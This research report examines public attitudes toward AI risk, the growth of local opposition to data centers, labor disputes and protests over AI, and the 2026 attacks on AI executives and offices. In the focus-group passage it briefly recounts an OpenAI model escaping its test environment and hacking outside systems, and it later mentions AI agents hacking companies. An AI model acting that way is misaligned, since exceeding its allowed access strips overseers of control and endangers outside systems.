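Some critics of the catastrophic-risk debate argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, while the second had equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

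Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines.

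| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect, so they applied a stricter standard. Only the two effects on catastrophe and the +0.18 for present harms met it. The best evidence for distraction is the −0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed the standard and did not reappear in the larger Study 3.

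*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as an example of a general pattern in which concerns add to each other. This pattern may hold for individuals but not for institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature that spends its session on electricity bills may have no time left for testing AI models, even if most voters want both.

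### Whether worry about jobs or bills carries over to safety rules

Because the backlash began with data centers and jobs, the more useful question is whether concern about those issues affects support for rules on dangerous models. A direct test would have some participants read about layoffs or power bills, then ask all of them about such rules. None of these experiments did that, but a few ran similar tests.

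*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which a message about AI replacing jobs raised support for AI regulation among people who knew more about technology. Menon and Zhang, however, found that a slight increase in job anxiety did not raise support even for policies to help displaced workers.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, covers focus groups held in July and August. Conservatives and liberals gave continuous reactions to a script that began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposed safety rules, such as government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. In the first round, participants supported the rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

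However, not all the participants found catastrophe plausible. The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and these did not persuade conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. The firm reports a sizable effect in both camps. But it did not assign the scripts at random, and the participants may have differed between rounds, so this is much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

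Most likely, worry about jobs and bills does not reduce support for safety rules, but does not by itself add much to it either. The Annenberg surveys fit this interpretation, since demand for AI regulation stayed about level while opposition to data centers rose sharply.

### Choosing between regulatory packages

Polls on safety rules seldom ask people to make trade-offs. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to choose between imaginary regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters when people have to weigh it against the others.

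Proposals that put safety first did 12 points better than those that put innovation first, or about 56% to 44%. This understates the preference, because in some pairs both proposals had the same aim and people had to decide on other grounds. If the aims were equally common and independent of each other, half of all pairs were like that. The share *p* who chose safety in the remaining pairs then satisfies

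0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × *p* = 0.56

so *p* is 0.62. A lead of 62% to 38% is clear, but it is far less lopsided than the 86% to 9% that Quinnipiac found for safety standards in the United States. The two figures cover different populations and questions, though some of the gap probably comes from asking people to choose.

The United States had one of the largest leads for safety, while China's was too small to distinguish from chance. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. These are the two leading AI powers, so their publics' views offer little support for an international agency like the one in Karnofsky's nearcast.

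People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, and left-right ideology made no difference. Lundgren and Tallberg did not randomly assign how risky people thought AI was, so this result does not show that frightening people would increase support for safety rules. People who already worry about AI may be more cautious in general. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not whether a company should be allowed to train or release a dangerous model. They also presented "innovation" as an abstract aim, without specifying what would be gained or lost.

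### Which harms make people willing to act

People can support a rule without acting to bring it about. In its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, planned experiments to find out which harms would move people to act. In March 2026 the group ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored highest on the resulting index, at 100. Job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act.

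*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also found extinction to be the weakest theme in a message test with 1,063 respondents, but in this test the strongest themes were jobs and children. Extinction may do badly partly because it is usually so abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes research in which the most compelling story also involved a catastrophic risk, but focused on an identifiable person, the hypothetical victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed.

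More than a quarter of the British participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. Signatures are better evidence than stated willingness, which may not lead to action. But signing takes only a few seconds, and the total doesn't show which harm prompted people to sign. News may also change how the harms rank. More participants wrote angrily about child safety in the week when coverage peaked of a scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to make sexual images.

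### Whether industry messages could reverse the trend

The results most favorable to the industry come from *Data Centers* (2026), a May poll of 1,010 registered voters by the Rainey Center, a policy organization. After hearing that modern data centers recycle their water, 37% said they had become more supportive and 6% less supportive. The Rainey Center concluded that opposition rests on misinformation and "crumbles when voters get the facts."

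The poll can't support such a strong conclusion. Everyone heard the message, so there was no control group, and respondents reported their own change of mind. Someone who already liked data centers could say "more supportive", as could someone who found the fact mildly reassuring but remained opposed. Respondents didn't hear the other side, and one of the most successful arguments claimed that new data centers bring their own power instead of using the grid, which opponents in many places would dispute.

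In July, the Rainey Center had 1,017 voters compare nine arguments in pairs. *Jobs Wins the Argument* reports that the jobs argument won 65% of its contests and the three national-security arguments came last. This ranks the arguments but doesn't show that any of them changes minds. In the May poll, 60% of voters thought AI would destroy jobs and three rebuttals made little difference, which suggests that the jobs argument also has limits.

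Citing competition with China looks like a poor answer to local complaints about data centers. Voters in the May poll heard that data centers might go abroad, including to China, if the United States did not build enough, but 48% still put local electricity and water concerns first, while 28% preferred making it easier to build at home. That 20-point gap was double the 10-point gap in February. Sweeping promises about AI also did badly in the Engagious focus groups, where participants did not believe many of the claims about longer lives, cheaper food and a stronger economy.

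Changing data center projects may win more support than changing the message about them. *NEW POLLING*, from the advocacy group Climate Power, reports that voters supported data centers running on clean power by 25 points and opposed those running on fossil fuels by 16. When asked to pick the more worrying of two issues, voters chose utility costs 64% of the time. But the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, on a Harvard-linked survey of 1,000 Americans, found that expected effects on quality of life mattered more. People may cite their bills when asked for a reason, but decide partly on whether they expect a data center to make their area less pleasant to live in.

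It is also unclear how much of the hostility is about the building itself. The Salata survey found that people judge data centers much as they judge other large industrial projects. By contrast, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concluded from a randomized experiment that people weigh the pros and cons of warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills but judge a data center by their opinion of the AI industry. The Salata survey dates from November 2025 and the institute began its research in June 2026, so they could both be right if attitudes changed in between. If the institute is right about current attitudes, quieter fans and recycled water will win back only some opponents.

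Even a good offer changes overall opinion little if few people hear about it. In March 2026, developers publicly pledged, alongside the White House, to pay for the new power generation their data centers need. Two months later, only 9% of voters in the Rainey Center poll had heard about the pledge, and 61% wanted Congress to make it binding. If a message moved everyone who heard it by 10 points, reached 9% of voters and kept 40% of its effect after a month, the remaining shift in overall opinion would be 10 × 0.09 × 0.4, or about 0.4 points. That is a small fraction of the rise in opposition to data centers during 2026. Companies can afford to repeat a message many times, but their opponents will answer it at public hearings.

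## Records of protest against data centers

Most fights over data centers take place in local government. A developer that wants to build on farmland or near homes usually needs a county or town to rezone the land, and residents can contact the officials who decide and vote them out. Several firms track these fights. Their totals show how fast opposition has spread since 2024, but don't reliably measure how much construction it has prevented.

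### From application to outcome

A dispute typically begins when a developer applies to rezone a site for a data center, or when a utility applies to build a substation or power line to serve one. If the zoning code already allows the building, residents may never get a hearing. Aurora, Illinois, had no zoning category for data centers and for years treated them as warehouses, so officials approved them without hearings, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026).

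When residents get a hearing, they organize for it. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers disputes up to March 2025, describes small groups with no legal structure that form in response to a single proposal. They recruit on social media, write letters and speak at public meetings. Larger organizations, such as local chapters of the Sierra Club, can add paid staff and money for lawsuits.

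A planning or zoning commission usually votes first, and an elected council then makes the decision. In Fort Worth, Texas, the commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, but the city council approved its zoning two months later. Officials can also delay a decision by passing a moratorium. Most last 6 to 12 months and give a local government time to study the effects and write permanent rules (Bommarito, 2026, *Moratorium Nation*).

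The developers of the Sentinel Grove Technology Park, better known as Project Jarvis, wanted to build a data center on old agricultural land near Port St. Lucie, Florida. Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reports that the project would have used up to 1 gigawatt of electricity, enough for a mid-size city, and brought in up to $13.5 billion of investment. The developers expected objections, so they planned to supply their own water and agreed to set the 60-foot buildings far enough back that drivers couldn't see them. The project still lost a key planning board vote in October 2025. The developers withdrew their application in February 2026, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed AI regulation in the state legislature. Residents made the project harder to approve, but it is unclear whether they would have stopped it without the change in state politics.

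Voters and courts can also reopen a decision made in a developer's favor. More than 500 people came to a town council meeting in Warrenton, Virginia, in 2023 over a data center that Amazon wanted to build. Town staff approved the site plan in April 2024, with 27 conditions. By the end of that year, every council member who had supported the project had lost reelection, and a court later ordered a delay of at least a year. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, as Fortune (2026) reported.

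### What Data Center Watch has counted

The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, a project of the consulting firm 10a Labs.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 |
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
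| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The figures for the second quarter of 2025 come from Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* and are included in that year's total. The annual total is a little uncertain because Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* gives it as $152 billion in one place and $156 billion in another.

Data Center Watch published its next update under the same title and described the first quarter of 2026 as roughly matching the scale of all of 2025. The quarter had 56% more projects than all of 2025 (75 compared with 48), but their total value was 17% lower ($130 billion compared with $156 billion). News outlets reported this comparison differently. The headline of Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026) said the quarter exceeded 2025, while the article said it matched. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition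 blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* incorrectly reported that the number of projects was the same.

Both comparisons can be true because the average project was smaller. The average value was about $3.3 billion in 2025, $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.5 billion in the second. Opponents may have started fighting ordinary projects as well as the largest ones. But the totals include only publicly disclosed values, so the average would also fall if fewer developers disclosed them.

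The number of disputed projects then fell from 75 to 45. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) notes that those 45 were still more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in the second quarter. A lower count doesn't necessarily mean weaker opposition, because a county that bans data centers before anyone applies never appears in the records as having blocked one.

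The number of groups more than doubled in one quarter and then grew by only 10 in the next. Part of the jump may come from a wider search, since Data Center Watch's first survey covered 28 states and its 2026 lists include groups in 49. The firm also counts groups that mainly oppose related projects such as power plants, and a group can be as small as a few neighbors with a Facebook page.

Petition signatures have grown even faster. Data Center Watch counted about 31,000 in the roughly three years before its first report and more than 235,000 in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, a single petition against a project in Tennessee drew over 500,000. People who live nowhere near a project can sign an online petition, so these figures are better evidence of national interest than of the strength of local opposition.

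### Why the dollar totals mislead

Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if the timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. In its first report, $18 billion of projects were blocked and $46 billion were delayed, so developers were still pursuing 72% of the "blocked or delayed" total.

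Data Center Watch's blocked total includes two projects that should count as delayed under its own rule, because their developers revived them. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Arizona in May 2024, then announced a similar one in the same area three months later, this time with the mayor's support. Another developer, DC Blox, withdrew a $500 million proposal near Richmond, Virginia, and returned three months later with a smaller one on the same site. Without these two projects, the blocked total is $3.3 billion.

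The delayed total includes projects that officials had already approved. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission rejected a data center, and the city council approved it after five more months of talks with the community. Officials approved a $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, in October 2024, but it was still listed as delayed in March 2025.

Relocation can inflate the totals much further, because Data Center Watch treats a similar proposal at a nearby site as a separate project. If three counties refused a $10 billion campus before a fourth accepted it, the records would show $30 billion blocked, although the developer had lost only time and the cost of three applications.

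Many proposed data centers would never have been built even without opposition, so a town that defeats a proposal may not have prevented any construction. Developers can pursue several sites when they need only one, or apply before they have a customer. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, counted 241 gigawatts of disclosed US data center projects at the end of 2025, of which only 33% was under active development.

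Other errors make the totals too low. Three of the 16 projects in the first report had no disclosed value, so the $64 billion total leaves them out. Developers also avoid some hostile counties, and no count of disputes includes the data centers they would have proposed there.

It is also hard to tell why a project failed. Rogelberg reported that a developer in Wake County, North Carolina, withdrew a 250-megawatt proposal after protests and petitions, but cited zoning changes that had delayed construction. Residents may have helped bring about those changes, or the project may have been in trouble for other reasons. Data Center Watch cautions that attributing delays to opposition alone is an oversimplification, since power supply, regulation and the market also matter, but few news stories repeat this caveat.

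A company that advises clients on political risk benefits when that risk looks large. Exponent (2025) notes that 10a Labs does research for AI companies and that Data Center Watch used language models and human analysts to compile its first report. That report lists every project with links to news stories, so readers can check it. Data Center Watch sells the project-level data behind its later reports, which makes the much larger totals for 2026 harder to check.

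### Projects that were canceled

Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate and energy news site Heatmap, keeps a narrower count of projects canceled after local opposition, leaving out delays. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) gives Heatmap's totals as two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 there were at least 20 more, worth over $41.7 billion.

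That is about a third of the value that Data Center Watch reported for the same quarter, which is close to the 28% blocked share in its first report. Figures from two firms working separately therefore suggest that developers have given up projects worth roughly a third of the "blocked or delayed" total, at least at those sites.

Heatmap also reports electricity demand, which is a closer measure of computing power than investment is. The projects canceled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. That is about 2% of Wood Mackenzie's 241 gigawatts, or 6% of the part under active development. Projects canceled in the first quarter of 2026 would have needed at least 3.5 gigawatts, roughly triple the quarterly average for 2025.

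Relae, another firm that tracks these projects, counted 16 cancellations due to community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of the projects and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. In Data Center Watch's first report, developers had withdrawn four of the six blocked projects. The numbers are small and come from different firms, but they suggest that officials have become more willing to refuse projects themselves.

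Relae valued its 16 projects at $64 billion, coincidentally the same total as in Data Center Watch's first report. A September paper by the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) had already attributed the older figure to local bans passed in 2026, although Data Center Watch stopped counting in March 2025.

### Local moratoria and bans

Local restrictions spread faster than cancellations. By early 2026, Heatmap Pro had recorded more than 60 towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or a restrictive ordinance, according to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*. By September it had recorded over 530.

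Other counts range from 54 to 632. The Bipartisan Policy Center identified 54 local moratoria in July, according to a report republished by the law firm Duane Morris. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban, though Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported that the real number was probably higher. The largest count, 632, comes from *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026), published by GatherGov, a company that monitors public meetings in more than 9,000 cities and counties. If this count is right, about 7% of those places had paused data centers.

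Much of the range in these counts comes from how hard each organization searched, since no central body collects local ordinances. The counts also use different definitions. Stan (2026), in *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in*, reported in August that more than 500 towns and counties had blocked or restricted data centers. Two months later, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave a lower number, but counted only moratoria and bans. Temporary pauses also expire, so a running total will include places where developers can build again.

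Many of these restrictions did not stop a specific project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several that local governments adopted before anyone had applied to build a data center. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months while it wrote environmental standards. Independence County, Arkansas, cited its limited water supply and imposed a moratorium through 2031.

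Tilton's *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (2026) also found that most bans were in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities were going to rural areas. A few hundred local bans could therefore leave developers plenty of land. Statewide pauses are harder to avoid, and New York and Texas had both adopted one by September, according to Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026).

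### What residents object to

Residents who oppose data centers most often cite higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. In Peculiar, Missouri, a group called "Don't Dump Data in Peculiar" complained about the look of a proposed $1.5 billion data center, its noise and its effect on home prices, and the city removed data centers from its zoning code. Data Center Watch found that Republican officials tended to criticize tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats talked more about the environment.

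Egan argues that communities oppose data centers for the same reasons they opposed fracking, wind farms and transmission lines, more than out of hostility to technology. The history of moratoria supports this. Some local governments in Washington State passed moratoria on cryptocurrency mining in 2018, and Bommarito also documents moratoria on renewable energy and battery storage. One dispute in Data Center Watch's first report predates the AI boom. Planners in Fairfax County, Virginia, postponed a data center indefinitely on November 16, 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

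Residents can fight a data center without distrusting AI, but distrust may have helped the movement grow. Data Center Watch reported that in some places a rumor of a data center was enough to set off organized resistance. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP have backed a national coalition of 500 groups that opposes unrestrained data center construction, and most of its supporters will never live next to the buildings they oppose. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that both the left and the right now have arguments against AI as well as data centers.

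Records of hearings probably understate this distrust. Officials who refuse a project need reasons that will survive a lawsuit, and noise or traffic is a safer reason than what the computers will be used for. People who mainly dislike AI therefore have reason to talk about noise instead. The surveys and experiments covered earlier avoid this problem, but their results differ on how much AI itself matters. Early bans don't settle the question either, because a town with no rules for data centers has good reason to pause projects while it writes some, even if its residents like AI.

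Some supporters of data centers blame foreign money for the opposition. Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a $100 billion project in Utah, has claimed that Chinese entities fund national groups opposing such projects. Experts told *Fortune* that the opposition is organic and that there is little evidence for his claim.

### Disputes in other countries

Similar fights began earlier in Europe, mostly over land and electricity. Amsterdam paused new data centers in 2019. In 2022, Meta gave up plans for a very large one in the Dutch town of Zeewolde after a party that opposed it won the most seats in the local election. At about the same time, Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin, mainly because the area was short of power rather than in response to protest. This limited construction more than most protests have.

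In Chile and Uruguay the main issue was water. A Chilean court partly reversed the permit for a Google data center in Santiago in 2024, and Google said it would redesign the project to use air cooling. It had also switched to air cooling in Uruguay, after protests during a severe drought in 2023. Google could address the complaint by changing the cooling equipment, although air cooling generally uses more electricity.

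### What companies offer, and whether it works

American developers have offered larger setbacks, quieter or smaller buildings, cooling systems that recycle water and their own power supplies. The results are mixed. Project Jarvis failed despite offering hidden buildings and a private water supply. In Warrenton, council members who had supported Amazon lost their seats even though the project came with 27 conditions. Tract did better in Arizona by choosing a site near an airport and working with officials before it announced the project. DC Blox moved its building farther from homes, onto land that didn't need rezoning.

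In these few cases, a new site or an early agreement seems to have helped more than extra features on an unpopular site. But the records can't show whether concessions work in general, because they cover only disputes and so leave out developers that offered good terms from the start and met no resistance. As a result, they contain many failed concessions and few successful ones.

A company's promise to pay for electricity addresses complaints about bills, but it can lead to new complaints if the company builds its own power plant, because residents may get a gas turbine next to the data center. Data Center Watch warned in its first report that projects with their own power supplies were likely to attract additional opposition for this reason.

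The broadest concession so far is the developers' March 2026 pledge to pay for new power generation, but there is little sign that it reduced local opposition. Local governments adopted more than 300 bans and moratoria between 2023 and the end of June 2026, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). The number kept rising over the summer. Data Center Watch counted fewer blocked and delayed projects in the quarter after the pledge, but the pledge is unlikely to explain the drop because so few voters had heard of it by May.

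Some residents assume that they will pay for utility upgrades. Lorraine McAvoy, a Wake County resident, told local media that the cost of a utility's infrastructure improvements "doesn't go to the developer" but to the utility's customers. Some developers have also caused distrust by asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Data Center Watch reports that concern about these agreements has led some states to restrict their use.

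Companies also have reason to doubt that a deal will last. King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project and a tax abatement in December 2023. Voters had already elected a new board, which decided within months to renegotiate, and then to reconsider the zoning of more than 500 acres of Amazon's land. The board wanted better infrastructure and wider buffers. A developer that expects renegotiation has less reason to make a generous first offer, since the next board may ask for more.

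## Protests over jobs and violence against people in the industry

Residents can object to a data center at a public hearing, but employers rarely need permission to replace staff with AI. Workers have won limits on AI mainly where a union contract gave them a chance to refuse. Street protests against AI companies remained small in 2026. In a few cases, people attacked executives, officials or buildings.

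### What unions have fought for

The best-known labor fight over AI took place in Hollywood in 2023. About 11,500 film and television writers struck from May to September, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, struck from July to November. Both unions also wanted more money from streaming, so AI was only one reason for the strikes. The resulting contracts restricted AI but didn't ban it. Studios can't require writers to use AI or treat its output as a writer's work, and they must get actors' consent and pay them when making digital replicas of them.

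AI was more central to SAG-AFTRA's strike against video game companies, which lasted from July 2024 to June 2025. The strike covered about 2,500 performers, who feared that companies would use recordings of their voices and movements to generate new performances. They also won consent and disclosure rules.

In more recent disputes, protection against AI has often been one demand among several. When members of the New York Times Guild rallied outside the newspaper's offices in May 2026, they wanted stronger protections against AI, affordable health care, guaranteed hybrid work and higher pay (Smith 2026, *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*). Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes unionization by tech workers as a second stage of the backlash, after the fights over data centers.

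Drivers have organized against driverless cars. In 2025, the Teamsters union and ride-hailing drivers in Boston protested against the robotaxi company Waymo's plans, and city councilors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every vehicle.

Some large labor disputes at AI companies have little to do with AI. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports that guards employed by staffing agencies at the California offices of five technology companies authorized an unfair-labor-practice strike. Such a strike protests an employer's conduct toward its workers or their union.

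### Why fear about jobs leads to few protests

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. If the companies are right about the cause, AI accounts for about 0.3% of layoffs.

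Fear of losing a job is far more common than layoffs. In a Gallup poll, 27% of workers said technology could make their job obsolete. That share would amount to more than 40 million people, or about 200 for every layoff in Goldman's count. Most of them still have their jobs, so they have no specific decision to protest and may not want to annoy their employer.

The count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Other job losses never appear as layoffs. *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) covers a report in which a union of nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers says Yale University's use of AI is shrinking the workforce through "passive automation" instead of mass layoffs. If a department doesn't replace a clerk who retires, the person who would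 have got the job next never finds out and has no coworkers to organize with.

Few people protest over AI and jobs compared with the number who fear job losses, partly because the losses are scattered. Disputes over whether AI caused the losses explain less of the gap, because residents organize against data centers even though they and the companies disagree about how much the centers add to power bills.

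A better explanation is that few workers have a formal way to contest the decision, as residents do at a zoning hearing. Hollywood's unions had expiring contracts, so the studios needed their agreement by a deadline. Boston's drivers could lobby a city government. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and in the private sector only about one in seventeen does.

Even unions may lose bargaining power over time. Strikes work because employers lose money when people stop working, and they lose less if AI can do some of the work. When the actors struck, studios could not make films without them. A vote against rezoning land for a data center counts just as much however capable AI becomes, so opponents may increasingly prefer to fight data center construction.

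jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) argues that people who feel powerless use whatever leverage they can find, and that data center fights are partly about other grievances. A *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima gives an example. Ndubisi Okoye, an advertising creative director and muralist in Detroit, filed a public comment against a power contract for an Oracle data center. Okoye's reasons included the environment, but also worry about what AI would do to opportunities for artists. One case doesn't show how common this is. Still, adults under 30 were both the most worried about jobs and the most opposed to local data centers in Annenberg's summer survey, which is what one would expect if some anger about work ends up at planning meetings.

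Job protests are smaller than data center protests by some measures and larger by others. The actors' strike involved far more people than any data center hearing, and some construction unions support data centers because their members build them. But opposition to data centers has produced more separate disputes and drawn in more people who did not already belong to an organization. By spring 2026, about 360,000 Americans were in Facebook groups opposed to the facilities, roughly four times as many as in December, according to To Vima.

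### Protests against AI development itself

Several groups want to stop or pause the development of more powerful AI, regardless of its effect on jobs or electricity bills. PauseAI's British branch wants the government to stop companies from developing the next generation of systems. StopAI uses civil disobedience, and police have arrested members who blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Stop the AI Race asks the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause if everyone else does. It rallied outside Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in September 2026 (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

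A newer group, Irreplaceable, has tried to unite these campaigners with people who have other complaints about AI. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that the group was founded by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national labor unions, and launched in August. On October 20 it held rallies across 50 cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organizations, including Stop the AI Race and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Only one partner, National Nurses United, is a labor union.

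Turnout at these protests has grown, but from almost nothing.

| Date | Protest | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | PauseAI UK, outside Google DeepMind in London | 2 |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, outside Anthropic in San Francisco | A few dozen to about 200 |
| October 20, 2026 | National walkout, outside OpenAI in San Francisco | About 24 |
| October 20, 2026 | National walkout, at the State University of New York at Purchase | Dozens |
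| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI march to Downing Street, London | Nearly 1,000 |
| December 5, 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds |

The San Francisco figure for March comes from Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) covered the New York campus. If those students and the protesters outside OpenAI were typical of the walkout, it drew perhaps one to three thousand people nationwide. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports that most of the marchers in November were young. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that the December march, organized by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug UK, also called for a halt to data center expansion.

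Many more people will sign up to a campaign than march for it. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that tens of thousands joined PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September, after news that AI agents had hacked companies and after warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Nearly 1,000 people marched two months later. If 20,000 had signed up and every marcher was one of them, just under 5% of those who signed up would have marched.

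The September surge is some evidence that warnings about extinction can mobilize people, which Social Change Lab's trial had seemed to contradict. But the warnings came at the same time as real incidents, and either could have caused the surge.

Organizers disagree about whether to broaden their message. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that rich technology workers talking about extinction won't draw hundreds of people to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centers will. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement built on those issues would eventually drop its concern about extinction. The October walkout combined the causes. Its rally outside OpenAI included signs about water and a speech by a Stop the AI Race organizer, but only about two dozen people came.

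### The attacks of 2026

In early April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis who had recently approved a data center. Gibson found a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" under the doormat and, two days later, a similar note with an obscenity. The notes suggest a motive, but To Vima's report does not name a suspect.

A few days later, at about 4 a.m. on April 10, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting fire to an exterior gate. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, arrived at OpenAI's headquarters. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges that he struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside (*Texas Man Faces Multiple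 Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Police found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, with names and addresses.

The evidence about motive is unusually direct, though no court has tested it yet. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that authorities said Moreno-Gama traveled from Texas intending to kill Altman. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) quotes court documents in which he wrote of "our impending extinction". He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years.

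Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer told a court in July that he was in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and is now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since a person in psychosis can act on ideas that many others hold peacefully.

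Within 48 hours of the firebombing, police arrested two more people, aged 23 and 25, over shots at Altman's home, then released them while the investigation continued. Neither reportedly had any connection to Moreno-Gama. No motive is known, so the shooting shouldn't count as an attack on AI.

Later incidents mostly involved property or public meetings. In September, about 10 people smashed windows at a building of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and sprayed graffiti, including "burn the data centers". *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that vandals also hit a second AI company's building nearby, and that US police have arrested scores of people after confrontations at local meetings. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) found that local officials were also receiving threats.

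Groups that warn about extinction quickly condemned the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with StopAI. The group restated its commitment to nonviolence.

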